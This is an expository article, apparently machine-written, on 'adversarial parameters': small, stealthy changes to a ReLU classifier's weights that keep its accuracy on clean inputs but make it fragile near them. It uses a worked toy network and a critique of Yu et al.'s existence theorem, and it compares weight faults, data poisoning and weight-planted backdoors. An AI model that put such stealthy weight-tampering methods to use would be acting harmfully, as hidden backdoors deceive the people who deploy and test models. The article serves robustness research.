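# Adversarial behaviour caused by changing the weights of ReLU networks

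## Networks, margins and the two kinds of perturbation

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class from an input, such as an image, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores also depend on the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A small change to either the input or the weights can make the output wrong. Changes to the input are better known. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too faint for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier mislabel a picture. Changes to the weights can do similar damage, and the two kinds of change can also be combined. Someone can alter a network's weights slightly so that it still labels a given input correctly but mislabels a very similar input that the original network labelled correctly. Testing the altered network on the original data would not reveal the problem.

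The mathematical results on this effect mostly concern ReLU networks. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(0, z), which acts on each unit separately: positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero. With one hidden layer, the network is

F(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here x is a list of n numbers. The matrix W₁ has one row for each hidden unit, W₂ has one row for each class, and the bias vectors b₁ and b₂ are constants added at each stage. A weight perturbation is a bounded change to any of the entries of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ that does not change the architecture.

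### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Two inputs, s and t, three hidden units and two classes, A and B, are enough to show the whole effect:

```
W₁ = |  1   0 |    b₁ = |  2   |    W₂ = | 10  0  0 |    b₂ = | 0 |
     |  1   0 |         |  2   |         |  0  9  0 |         | 2 |
     |  0   1 |         | -0.5 |
```

When s and t lie between −1 and 1, the first two hidden units both equal s + 2, and the scores are 10s + 20 for A and 9s + 20 for B. The answer is A when s is positive and B when s is negative. The third hidden unit computes ReLU(t − 0.5), but its outgoing weights are zero, so for now it does not affect the scores.

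Suppose the data are six points, all with t = 0. Class A has s = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and class B has s = -0.3, -0.5 and -0.7. The network labels all six correctly. The t-axis is an unused direction because it is orthogonal to all the data, so first-layer weights along it don't affect the output on the data.

The margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) uses the same definition. The label flips when the margin falls below zero. At the point x₀ = (0.5, 0), the scores are 25 and 24.5, so the margin is 0.5. For any input of class A, the margin of this network is s.

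A network is locally robust at an input, for a given distance, if every input within that distance receives the same label. The robustness radius is the largest such distance. Changing the label of x₀ requires lowering s from 0.5 to below zero, so the radius is 0.5 (at exactly that distance the two scores tie). The network is locally robust at x₀ for a distance of 0.2. It is also robust for that distance at the other five points, the closest of which lie 0.3 from the boundary.

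The exact radius is hard to compute for large networks. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, describe a common substitute, which is to divide the margin by how steeply it changes as the input moves. When input changes are measured in the max norm, this steepness is the sum of the absolute values of the margin's partial derivatives. In the example, the derivatives are 1 along s and 0 along t, so the estimate is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which is exact because the scores are linear around x₀. A network can therefore lose robustness either because its margin shrinks or because the margin becomes steeper while its size stays the same.

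All of this depends on how one measures distance. Four norms recur in the literature:

- The max norm is the size of the largest single entry of a vector or matrix. For the vector (0.3, −0.4) it is 0.4, and for W₁ above it is 1.
- The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. For (0.3, −0.4) it is 0.5.
- The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of a matrix's entries, written out as one long vector. W₁ has three entries equal to 1 and the rest zero, so its Frobenius norm is √3, about 1.73.
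- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, in Euclidean length. W₁ sends (1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which has length √2, and it stretches no vector by more, so its spectral norm is about 1.41.

The distances around x₀ in the example are in the max norm, which Yu and colleagues use for both inputs and weights in their existence theorem. A bound of γ in this norm lets every weight in the network change by up to γ at once.

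### The question

Suppose a network labels an input x₀ correctly, and that its weights may change by at most γ and the input by at most ε. The question is whether, after some allowed weight change, the network still labels x₀ correctly but gives a different label to some input within ε of x₀. If the original network already gives such an input a different label, the answer is trivially yes, so the interesting case is a network that is locally robust at x₀ for the distance ε.

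In the example, with γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, we change two zeros in the second column of W₁, the first to −0.1 and the second to 0.1. The first two hidden units become s − 0.1t + 2 and s + 0.1t + 2. With output weights of 10 and 9, the margin for class A becomes s − 1.9t. Since t is zero at all six data points, their scores do not change. But at the input (0.3, 0.2), which lies within 0.2 of x₀, the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.38 = −0.08, and the label flips.

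To see where the error comes from, write Δ for the change to W₁ and d for the change to the input, here (−0.2, 0.2). What reaches the first layer then changes by

W₁d + Δx₀ + Δd.

The first term, the effect of the input change on the original network, lowers the margin by 0.2. The second, the effect of the weight change on the original input, is zero. The last, Δd, is the interaction term, the product of the weight change and the input change, so it vanishes if either is absent. It lowers the margin by 0.38. Together the two perturbations take the margin from 0.5 to −0.08 and flip the label, which neither does alone. The weight change leaves the margin at x₀ at 0.5 but raises the slope from 1 to 2.9, so the radius formula now gives about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

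The example is slightly contrived to keep the numbers readable. A change of 0.1 has a large effect because the output weights, 10 and 9, are big and nearly cancel on the data. In a network with modest weights, a small change needs some other source of amplification to have a large effect, such as a large number of hidden units.

### Adversarial parameters

Yu and colleagues call modified weights adversarial parameters if they differ only slightly from the original weights, leave the network's accuracy over the distribution of ordinary inputs almost unchanged, and make the network much less robust, meaning that far more inputs have a misclassified neighbour. In their version for a single input x₀, which is the question above, the altered network labels x₀ correctly but misclassifies an input within ε of it.

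The single-input version is easier to satisfy than it looks. In the example, lowering the first entry of b₁ from 2 to 1.96 and changing nothing else makes the margin s − 0.4. The point x₀ keeps its label with a margin of 0.1, but the input (0.3, 0), which is within 0.2 of x₀, now gets the label B. This satisfies the single-input version with a smaller weight change than before, but only by moving the boundary towards x₀. Because (0.3, 0) is also a data point, the accuracy drops. The accuracy condition rules out crude changes of this kind, which is why constructions that work through the interaction term are more interesting than ones that only use up the margin.

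One measure of robustness across a dataset is adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that keep their correct label under every input change within ε. In practice, researchers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest perturbation they can find within that bound. Yu and colleagues combine the two requirements, "almost the same" accuracy and "much less" robustness, into an adversarial rate. If the new accuracy is γ₁ times the old one and the new robustness is γ₂ times the old one, the rate is γ₁(1 − γ₂), with each ratio capped at 1. (These γs are unrelated to the bound γ on the weights.) A rate of 1 would mean intact accuracy and no robustness. In the example, the change to W₁ leaves accuracy at six out of six. Adversarial accuracy for ε = 0.2 falls from six out of six to two out of six, since only the points at s = 0.7 and −0.7 are far enough from the boundary to keep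 their correct label under every change within ε. The adversarial rate is therefore two thirds.

### What adversarial parameters are not

An ordinary adversarial attack changes the input and leaves the weights fixed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion in its taxonomy of machine learning attacks, and defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The original network in the example has such inputs too, but the nearest ones to x₀ lie just beyond a distance of 0.5, and adversarial parameters bring them closer.

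A weight fault makes the network misclassify the clean input itself. Evans and Tanner derived the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen change in the scores. For the last layer and one input, this change is proportional to the hidden units' values at that input. At x₀ those values are (2.5, 2.5, 0), and moving four entries of W₂ by 0.05 each, a change with Frobenius norm 0.1, removes the margin of 0.5. Moving them by 0.06 makes the network classify x₀ as B. This change is smaller than the one that produced the adversarial parameters, but it is easier to notice because the point at s = 0.3 flips as well. To avoid such side effects, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, searched for weight changes that misclassify chosen images while all the other images keep their labels. They reported that several such faults could coexist without a loss of overall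 test accuracy. Testing one of the chosen images would still reveal the error, whereas testing x₀ does not reveal adversarial parameters.

Data poisoning changes the weights indirectly, through training examples that the attacker inserts or modifies. Suppose that training sets the second entry of b₂ so that the boundary falls halfway between the average s of each class. If someone adds three points at s = 0.9 with the false label B, the average for B rises from −0.5 to 0.2, the boundary moves from 0 to 0.35, and the point at s = 0.3 gets the wrong label. NIST has a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks in which the adversary controls the parameters directly, and adversarial parameters would fall under that heading.

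A backdoor makes a network produce the attacker's chosen output when a fixed pattern, called the trigger, is added to an input. NIST's example of a trigger is a square of white pixels. Raising the third hidden unit's outgoing weight to class B from 0 to 4 creates a backdoor here, because the margin for class A becomes s − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5). Setting t = 1 now turns every input of class A into a B, whatever its s. The margin is unchanged for t up to 0.5, so the robustness radius at x₀ is still 0.5. Backdoors usually enter through poisoned data, but Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, planted them by changing the weights of trained networks within a max-norm bound. Both backdoors and adversarial parameters can therefore come from weight changes. They differ in that a backdoor needs one pattern that works across inputs, which may be large and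 conspicuous, while adversarial parameters need a small change near each input, which can vary between inputs.

The table compares the cases. The last column gives the number of data points that keep their correct label under every input change of up to 0.2.

| Case | What changes | Label of x₀ | Correct, of 6 | Robust at 0.2, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial input | the input only, by more than 0.5 | A | 6 | 6 |
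| Adversarial parameters | two entries of W₁, by 0.1 | A | 6 | 2 |
| Weight fault | four entries of W₂, by 0.06 | B | 4 | 3 |
| Poisoned data | three false training points; b₂ follows | A | 5 | 4 |
| Backdoor | one entry of W₂, from 0 to 4 | A | 6 | 6 |

The categories can overlap. In this tiny network, the adversarial parameters in the second row are also a backdoor, because they send every input of class A to B when t = 1. But not every backdoor consists of adversarial parameters, since the one in the last row doesn't reduce robustness at a distance of 0.2.

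### Where the idea came from

Researchers had shown by 2004 that small changes could defeat linear spam filters, and NIST credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to find adversarial inputs for neural networks by following gradients. Research on changing the weights began with concern about hardware. By Yu and colleagues' account, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, were the first to show that changed parameters can make a network misclassify a given input. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, then introduced the stealth attack, in which the attacker modifies a small part of the system, perhaps a single unit, so that its output changes on a chosen trigger input but stays practically the same on a validation set the attacker has never seen.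 Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, distinguished this from data poisoning because it needs no retraining and, with ReLU units, can leave the validation outputs exactly unchanged. Stealth attacks do not aim to reduce robustness, however, and the trigger need not be close to any ordinary input. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounded how much the margin of a ReLU network can change when the input and the weights are perturbed at once. In 2022, Yu and colleagues made loss of robustness the goal and proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer always has adversarial parameters for a given input, however small γ and ε are.

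## A weight change that makes one input fragile

The two-input network was easy to damage because its output weights were large and nearly cancelled. In Theorem 4.1 of Yu and colleagues, the same effect comes from the network's size, with many entries in the input and many units in the hidden layer. The network has one hidden layer of n₁ ReLU units, takes n numbers as input and labels x₀ correctly. It must meet three conditions, which involve five constants.

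- C1: Within a distance a of x₀, in the max norm, any two class scores differ by less than A. The correct class therefore never leads by as much as A near x₀.
- C2: Take any hidden unit and any two classes. The unit's output weights to those two classes differ by more than c, so no unit is neutral between them.
- C3: At x₀, at least a share η of the hidden units have values above b. These units are clearly switched on.

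Now choose a weight bound γ and an input bound ε smaller than a, and suppose that

n₁ > 2A / (min{εγ(n − 1), b} · c · η).

Then some weight perturbation of at most γ per entry makes the network mislabel an input within ε of x₀ while still labelling x₀ correctly. The required width grows with the lead A that the perturbation has to overcome. As long as εγ(n − 1) is below b, halving both γ and ε quadruples the required width.

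### Making the interaction term large

Write δ for the input change (the d of the earlier example) and Δ for the change to W₁, the only weights that the proof touches. Before the biases and the ReLU, the hidden layer of the altered network computes

(W₁ + Δ)(x₀ + δ) = W₁x₀ + W₁δ + Δx₀ + Δδ.

If every row of Δ is orthogonal to x₀, the third term is zero. The weight change then affects the output only through the interaction term Δδ, which the proof makes as large as possible.

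For one hidden unit, the interaction term is the dot product of a row of Δ, whose entries have size at most γ, and δ, whose entries have size at most ε. It is a sum of n products, so it cannot exceed nεγ. It reaches that value when every entry has the maximum size and the row and δ have matching signs. The only obstacle to reaching it is that the row must also be orthogonal to x₀.

Lemma 6.1 shows that for any nonzero x₀ there is a vector v that is orthogonal to x₀, has entries of size at most 1, and has a squared length ‖v‖² of at least n − 1, close to the maximum of n. The proof starts by dividing the entries of x₀ into two groups so that the sums of their absolute values are as close as possible. Let k be the difference between the sums, and let m be the size of a nonzero entry in the group with the larger sum. Moving that entry to the other group would change the difference to |k − 2m|.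 This cannot be smaller than k, because k is already the smallest possible difference, so k is at most m.

The entries of v start at 1 for the group with the larger sum and −1 for the other, with the sign reversed wherever x₀ is negative, so v·x₀ = k. Shrinking the chosen entry of v from size 1 to 1 − k/m makes the product zero and leaves the other n − 1 entries at size 1. For x₀ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2), the best division puts 0.9 in one group and the rest, which sum to 1.0, in the other. The difference k is 0.1, and shrinking the first entry gives v = (0.8, 1, −1, 1), with a squared length of 3.64.

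### The proof

Pick any wrong class as the rival. For hidden unit i, let gᵢ be its output weight to the correct class minus its output weight to the rival. A unit with positive gᵢ favours the correct class, and one with negative gᵢ favours the rival. Let s be the list of signs that hurt the correct class: −1 where gᵢ is positive and +1 where it is negative. The weight change is

Δ = γ s vᵀ,

so every row of Δ is either γv or −γv, and no entry exceeds γ.

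The change does not alter the value of any hidden unit or class score at x₀, because Δx₀ = γ s (v·x₀) = 0.

At the input x₀ + εv, the weight change adds

Δ(x₀ + εv) = εγ‖v‖² s

to what the hidden units receive. Each unit shifts by at least εγ(n − 1), downwards if it favours the correct class and upwards if it favours the rival. The ReLU may absorb some of this. A unit that is already at zero cannot go lower, and a unit far below its threshold may stay at zero even after a push upwards. But the ReLU never reverses the direction of a shift, so none of these changes can help the correct class.

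A unit whose value is above b at x₀ + εv cannot completely absorb the shift. An upward shift raises the value by the full amount, and a downward shift lowers it either by the full amount or to zero, which is a drop of more than b. The value therefore changes by at least min{εγ(n − 1), b}, and C2 guarantees that this lowers the correct class's score by more than c times as much.

It remains to count these units. C3 counts them at x₀, while the argument needs them at x₀ + εv. Before the ReLU, what a unit receives at x₀ is the average of what it receives at x₀ + εv and at x₀ − εv. A unit above b at x₀ must therefore be above b at one of those two points or both. So at least half of the ηn₁ units are above b at one of the points, and if that point is x₀ − εv, the proof uses −v in place of v. By C1 the original lead over the rival at the chosen point is below A, so after the weight change it is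 below

A − (ηn₁/2) · c · min{εγ(n − 1), b}.

This is negative once n₁ exceeds the threshold in the theorem, and the label flips.

As far as the interaction term is concerned, a better choice of Δ could gain almost nothing. The joint bound that Tsai and colleagues derived, applied to the first layer of a network with one hidden layer, limits the change in the margin to

Σ|gᵢ| · (γ‖x₀‖₁ + ε‖W₁‖∞ + εγn).

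Here ‖x₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x₀, and ‖W₁‖∞ is the largest such sum over the rows of W₁. The three terms in the brackets cover the weight change alone, the input change alone and their interaction. For the interaction term, the construction achieves at least εγ(n − 1) of the possible εγn.

### A worked example

Take an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels, so n = 10,000, and a network with 200 hidden units, each with value 0.5 at x₀. There are two classes. The differences gᵢ are +0.03 for 100 units and −0.01 for the other 100, and the output biases are equal. The margin at x₀ is

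100 × 0.03 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

A typical first-layer weight is 0.01. Let γ = 0.001, a tenth of that, and let ε = 0.03. Suppose that every entry of v is 1 or −1, and that v is orthogonal to x₀ and to every row of W₁. The original network then does not respond to v, so its hidden units have the same values at x₀ + εv as at x₀.

In the altered network, each hidden unit shifts by 0.03 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 0.3 at x₀ + εv. The units that favour the correct class drop from 0.5 to 0.2, and the others rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The margin becomes

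100 × 0.03 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

| Margin | at x₀ | at x₀ + εv |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 1 |
| Altered weights | 1 | −0.2 |

In 10,000 dimensions, requiring v to be orthogonal to 201 vectors (x₀ and the 200 rows) barely reduces how long v can be. The vectors that satisfy these conditions and have entries between −1 and 1 form a polytope. We take v to be a corner of this polytope, where at most 201 entries lie strictly between −1 and 1 and all the others are exactly 1 or −1. The squared length of v is therefore at least 9,799, and in the worst case the margin ends at −0.18 instead of −0.2. Lemma 6.1 is the same fact for a single vector.

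The original network is also reasonably robust at x₀. If its first-layer weights are randomly 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute values of the margin's partial derivatives add up to about 25, and dividing the margin by this sum gives a radius of about 0.04. After the weight change, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.025 along v.

Yu and colleagues point out that any sufficiently small change to a set of adversarial parameters leaves them adversarial, because the scores depend continuously on the weights. In the example, if the average pixel is 0.5, every first-layer weight can move by a further 0.000009 in either direction without undoing the error at x₀ + εv or creating one at x₀.

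The weight change can affect the network's output on other images even when those images are unperturbed. If another image x has v·x = 100, a slight imbalance for 10,000 pixels, the weight change moves its hidden units by 0.1. If x also switches on the same units as x₀ and has the same correct class, its margin falls by 0.4. Theorem 4.1 covers only x₀, and keeping a whole dataset correct requires a v that is orthogonal to every image in it.

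### Why C2 fails for wide random networks

The theorem does not cover this example. The margin at x₀ is 1, so A must be more than 1. Even with A = 1, c = 0.01, b = 0.5 and η = 1, which is slightly more generous than the conditions allow, the threshold is 2/(0.3 × 0.01), or about 667 hidden units, whereas the label flips with 200. One factor of 2 comes from the step that keeps only half of the active units, although v leaves all of them active here. Another comes from using C2's minimum output-weight difference of 0.01 for every unit, although the average difference is 0.02. Without these two factors, the threshold would be about 167.

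In a wide network with random weights, the loss from C2 is far more than a factor of 2, because the smallest of many random numbers is usually tiny. If the n₁ differences gᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, two lemmas in *Order statistics of vectors with dependent coordinates, and the Karhunen–Loève basis* (Litvak and Tikhomirov, 2016) show that the expected value of the smallest |gᵢ| is between about 0.63σ/n₁ and 1.25σ/n₁. The theorem requires n₁c to be large, but c must be smaller than the smallest |gᵢ|, so the expected value of n₁c is at most about 1.25σ, however wide the network is. For σ = 0.02 this limit is 0.025, while the theorem requires n₁c to be about 6.7 with the constants of the example.

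This undermines an argument that Yu and colleagues make for the generality of their result. They reason that training usually stops near a local minimum of the loss, so the weights can be treated as random values and C2 and C3 can hold. For any single network, this is reasonable for C2, because two random weights almost never coincide and so some positive c exists. But they also conclude that a sufficiently wide network has adversarial parameters arbitrarily close to its original weights, which requires a c that does not shrink as the network widens, and random weights don't provide one.

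Fortunately the proof can do without C2. Let D be the sum of |gᵢ| over the units whose values exceed b at x₀. Each of these units still exceeds b at x₀ + εv or at x₀ − εv, so at one of the two points the surviving units account for at least half of D. The lead over the rival there falls by at least (D/2) · min{εγ(n − 1), b}, and the label flips if

D > 2A / min{εγ(n − 1), b}.

A few neutral units now do no harm because they add nothing to the sum. The new condition also involves only the correct class and one rival class, whereas C2 covers every pair of classes, or 45 pairs for a ten-class problem.

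Unlike n₁c, the sum D grows with width for random weights. It is about 0.8σηn₁, because the average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is about 0.8σ. How much this helps depends on how σ changes with width. A common initialisation makes σ proportional to 1/√n₁, so D grows like √n₁ if η stays fixed. If σ instead shrinks like 1/n₁, D does not grow with width.

Yu and colleagues found that widening VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, by up to 2.5 times did not make the attack more effective. With weight changes of up to 4%, the adversarial rate was 0.32 at the original width and between 0.26 and 0.30 for the wider versions. They suggest that much of the extra width is redundant. The result does not support the idea that width alone creates the weakness, although an experiment on a deep network does not directly test a theorem about one hidden layer.

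### The bound on the scores and the share of active units

Yu and colleagues write that the constants in C1 clearly exist. This is true for any given network, because its scores are continuous and therefore bounded near x₀, but keeping A fixed as the network gets wider is a stronger assumption. The condition on D implies that D·b is more than 2A. Each active unit has a value above b, so the absolute values of the active units' contributions to the lead add up to more than 2A. But the signed contributions of all the units, plus the biases, must total less than A. Large contributions must therefore nearly cancel, as they did in the two-input network. This happens when the output weights are random, but training may undo some of the cancellation because it tends to widen the correct class's lead.

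When the input has more entries than the hidden layer has units, one can avoid A altogether by choosing v as in the worked example, orthogonal to the rows of W₁ as well as to x₀. The hidden units then have the same values at x₀ + εv as at x₀ until the weights change. All the active units stay active, the factor of 2 disappears, and the lead to overcome is simply the lead at x₀. The label flips if

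D · min{εγ(n − n₁ − 1), b} > the lead over the rival at x₀.

In the example, D is 4 and the minimum is at least 0.29, which gives 1.18, more than the lead of 1. This version gets weaker as n₁ approaches n, because v must be orthogonal to each additional row of W₁.

The cap at b is also stricter than necessary. It applies only to units that the weight change pushes down, since they cannot fall below zero, while units that favour the rival can rise without limit. If ε is 0.06 in the example, the shift is 0.6, so the first hundred units stop at zero, the other hundred reach 1.1, and the margin is −1.1. If every unit favoured the correct class and the output biases were equal, pushing all the units to zero would only produce a tie, however large the shift. Misclassification therefore requires at least some units, or the biases, to favour the rival.

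C3 is the most plausible of the three conditions at initialisation, when about half of a network's ReLU outputs are nonzero, but this share tends to fall during training. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) documents much lower shares in trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and also finds sparse activity in plain fully connected networks. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the average share of active hidden units in two-layer networks of different widths trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, the share rose at first and then fell steadily when the training data was correctly labelled, but the trend was different when some labels were deliberately wrong.

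Treating η as a constant when the width changes is therefore unsafe. A falling η does not by itself make the construction fail, because D can still grow if the number of active units grows. However, C3 requires the units to exceed b, not just to be nonzero, and a unit that is barely switched on contributes little when the weight change pushes it down.

### Does the new input stay a valid image?

Yu and colleagues define their networks on inputs with entries between 0 and 1, the usual range for pixels, but they do not check in the proof that x₀ + εv stays in that range. Almost every entry of v is 1 or −1, so almost every pixel moves by the full ε. A white pixel that moves up, or a black one that moves down, leaves the range. In the lemma, v equals 1 wherever x₀ is zero, which keeps black pixels in the range. But if a later step of the proof replaces v by −v, every black pixel becomes negative.

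A simple repair is to apply the lemma only to pixels with values between ε and 1 − ε, and set v to zero on the rest. Both x₀ + εv and x₀ − εv are then valid images, and the proof works as before with n replaced by the number of these pixels. This weakens the result only slightly for a photograph with few extreme pixels, but much more for MNIST digits, where most pixels are pure black.

The difference can decide whether the label flips. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 pixels in the worked example are pure black or pure white, and that v does not change them. The shift is then at most 0.18 instead of 0.3, and the margin at x₀ + εv is 0.28, so the network still gives the right answer. Flipping the label with the same γ would require an ε of about 0.042.

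### Errors in the text and the published version

One line of the proof gives n − 1 as a lower bound on the length of v, but it should be a lower bound on the squared length. A vector with 10,000 entries of size at most 1, for example, has a length of at most 100. The mistake is harmless because the formula for the shift just before it uses the squared length, which is at least n − 1 by the lemma.

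A corollary to the theorem has a more substantial gap. With the robustness radius as the measure of robustness, Yu and colleagues conclude that the altered weights have an adversarial rate above 1 − ε/a. This holds if the original radius was larger than a, but C1 does not guarantee that, because it limits how far apart the scores are without requiring the correct class to keep the highest score. Suppose the original radius is 0.04, as in the worked example, and C1 holds with a = 0.3. For ε = 0.03, the corollary gives a rate above 0.9, but the theorem guarantees only that the radius drops from 0.04 to 0.03 or less, which is a rate of at least 0.25.

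This proof comes from the preprint that Yu and colleagues posted in March 2022 and did not revise. A later version appeared at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. In its abstract, they state that they prove that nearly perfect adversarial parameters exist under reasonable conditions, both in the max norm and in the L₀ norm, which counts how many weights change, regardless of the size of each change.

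## Why high dimension helps, and why the choice of norm matters

In the worked example, changes of at most 0.001 per weight and 0.03 per pixel shifted each hidden unit by 0.3, because 10,000 tiny products all had the same sign. (All figures for this example are our own arithmetic on invented weights, not measurements.)

### Adding up many small products

We can also see this in terms of length. A vector with n entries of size at most ε can have a Euclidean length of ε√n. The input change in the example has length 0.03 × 100 = 3, and each row of the weight change has length 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Here the vectors are parallel, so the dot product is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, or εγn in general.

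Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for input changes alone. If a linear unit has n weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by εmn, while the max norm of the input change is ε however large n is. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

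If the signs are random and independent, most of the sum cancels, and n products of size εγ typically add up to about εγ√n in magnitude, with either sign equally likely. In the example this is 0.003, a hundredth of the aligned value. A random weight change also moves about half of the hidden units in favour of the correct class, so their effects mostly cancel. Through the interaction term, it typically changes the margin at x₀ + εv by about 0.001, whereas the aligned change lowers it by 1.2.

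Choosing the input change after seeing the random weight change helps only a little. If W₁ has random entries of size 0.01, adding independent random numbers of size 0.001 makes a typical entry 0.5% larger, because √(0.01² + 0.001²) is about 0.01005. The margin also gets 0.5% steeper. Yu and colleagues also found random weight changes much less damaging than optimised ones in deep image classifiers.

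Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar cancellation when they trained networks on noisy images. A network trained with random noise on every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, only slightly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the rate to 17.9%.

### Weights of a realistic size

The expression εγn grows in proportion to n only if γ stays fixed, but weights normally shrink as n grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, which keeps the unit's output on the same scale whatever the number of inputs. A typical weight then has size σ/√n, where σ does not depend on n, so the effect of the worst input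 change grows like √n, rather than like n as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted.

The same correction applies to the weight change. If every weight may change by a fraction ρ of the typical weight, then γ = ρσ/√n, and each hidden unit shifts by about

εγn = ρσε√n.

The example has σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1. With 100 inputs, the typical weight would be 0.1 and the weight change 0.01, so each unit would shift by 0.03 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.03. This would lower the margin of 1 by 0.12. Even if the input change is also the worst one for the original weights, the margin stays at about 0.80 and the label does not change. With 10,000 inputs, the same 10% weight change shifts each unit by 0.3 and lowers the margin by 1.2.

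Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth holds at initialisation for ReLU networks with a wide range of standard architectures, including convolutional ones. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation weakened and eventually removed it.

High dimension amplifies an ordinary weight fault even more. If the rows of the weight change line up with x₀ instead of v, and the image's 10,000 pixels average 0.5, a change of 0.001 per weight moves each unit by 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 on the unmodified image. The interaction term is much weaker, and it matters only because it does not change the output at x₀.

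### What the weight change adds to the input change

An input change can move a single hidden unit much further than this weight change does. The absolute values of n Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ/√n add up to about 0.8σ√n, so the worst input change moves the unit by about 0.8σε√n. In the example, that is 2.4, eight times the shift of 0.3 from the weight change.

But the same input change barely moves the other 199 units. Random rows in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so a change aligned with one row moves each of the other units by only about σε, or 0.03, with random signs. Goodfellow and colleagues made the related observation that one input change usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes in a classifier's output layer.

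With the original weights, no single input change is best for every unit, so the best compromise is to push each one a little. The average push in the harmful direction is at most about 0.8σε√(n/n₁), which is 0.17 in the example. The weight change gives every row a component along the same v, so the single input change εv moves all 200 units by 0.3.

The two effects can also work together. In the worked example, v was orthogonal to the rows of W₁, which made the calculation simple but wasted an opportunity. One can instead choose v close to the direction in which the original margin falls fastest, with a small correction to keep it orthogonal to x₀. The original slope is about 25, and the interaction term adds

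Σ|gᵢ| · γn = 4 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 40.

The new slope is about 65, so the estimated robustness radius falls from 0.04 to 0.015. With the earlier v, the label flipped at 0.025.

The table shows the effect of the same 10% weight change on networks with different numbers of inputs. The hidden layer, the margin of 1 and σ = 1 stay the same.

| Inputs | Typical weight | Shift per unit at ε = 0.03 | Estimated radius before | Estimated radius after |
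|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The weight change divides the radius by about 2.6 in every row, because a higher input dimension strengthens the input change and the interaction term equally. A wider hidden layer makes the weight change more effective. If the output-weight differences gᵢ are independent and Gaussian, the slope grows by a factor of about 1 + ρ√n₁. For a 10% change (ρ = 0.1), this factor is about 2.4 with 200 hidden units and 11 with 10,000.

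Whether a given ε is large enough depends on the input dimension. For ε = 0.03, the altered network becomes vulnerable at an input dimension of about 2,600, and the original network at about 17,000. The weight change turns a locally robust network into a fragile one only between these two dimensions, because it is too weak below the first and the original network is already vulnerable above the second.

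These figures depend on the rows of W₁ being random. Training may align some rows with one another. An input change alone can then move many units, and the weight change adds proportionally less.

They also assume that the margin changes roughly linearly with the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this for deep networks. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of input space, and the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. In the paper's experiments, however, the line between them crossed many regions, and more than a line in a random direction did. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that estimates from the slope at the original image closely match the measured vulnerability. The two findings are compatible because the margin can be nearly linear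 overall even if its slope changes slightly at many region boundaries. For one hidden layer, the proof of Theorem 4.1 does not need the assumption, because a ReLU can shrink or remove a change in its input but never reverse it.

### Small in which norm?

A typical entry of the weight change in the example is a tenth the size of a typical entry of W₁. The next table compares the original weights, a random change and the aligned change by typical entry size and by two norms.

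| | W₁ | Random change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Frobenius norm | 14.1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Spectral norm | 1.14 | 0.11 | 1.41 |
| Interaction term per unit | – | about 0.003 | 0.3 |

Entry size and the Frobenius norm do not distinguish the harmless random change from the harmful aligned one. In the spectral norm, the random change is still 10% as large as W₁, but the aligned change is larger than W₁.

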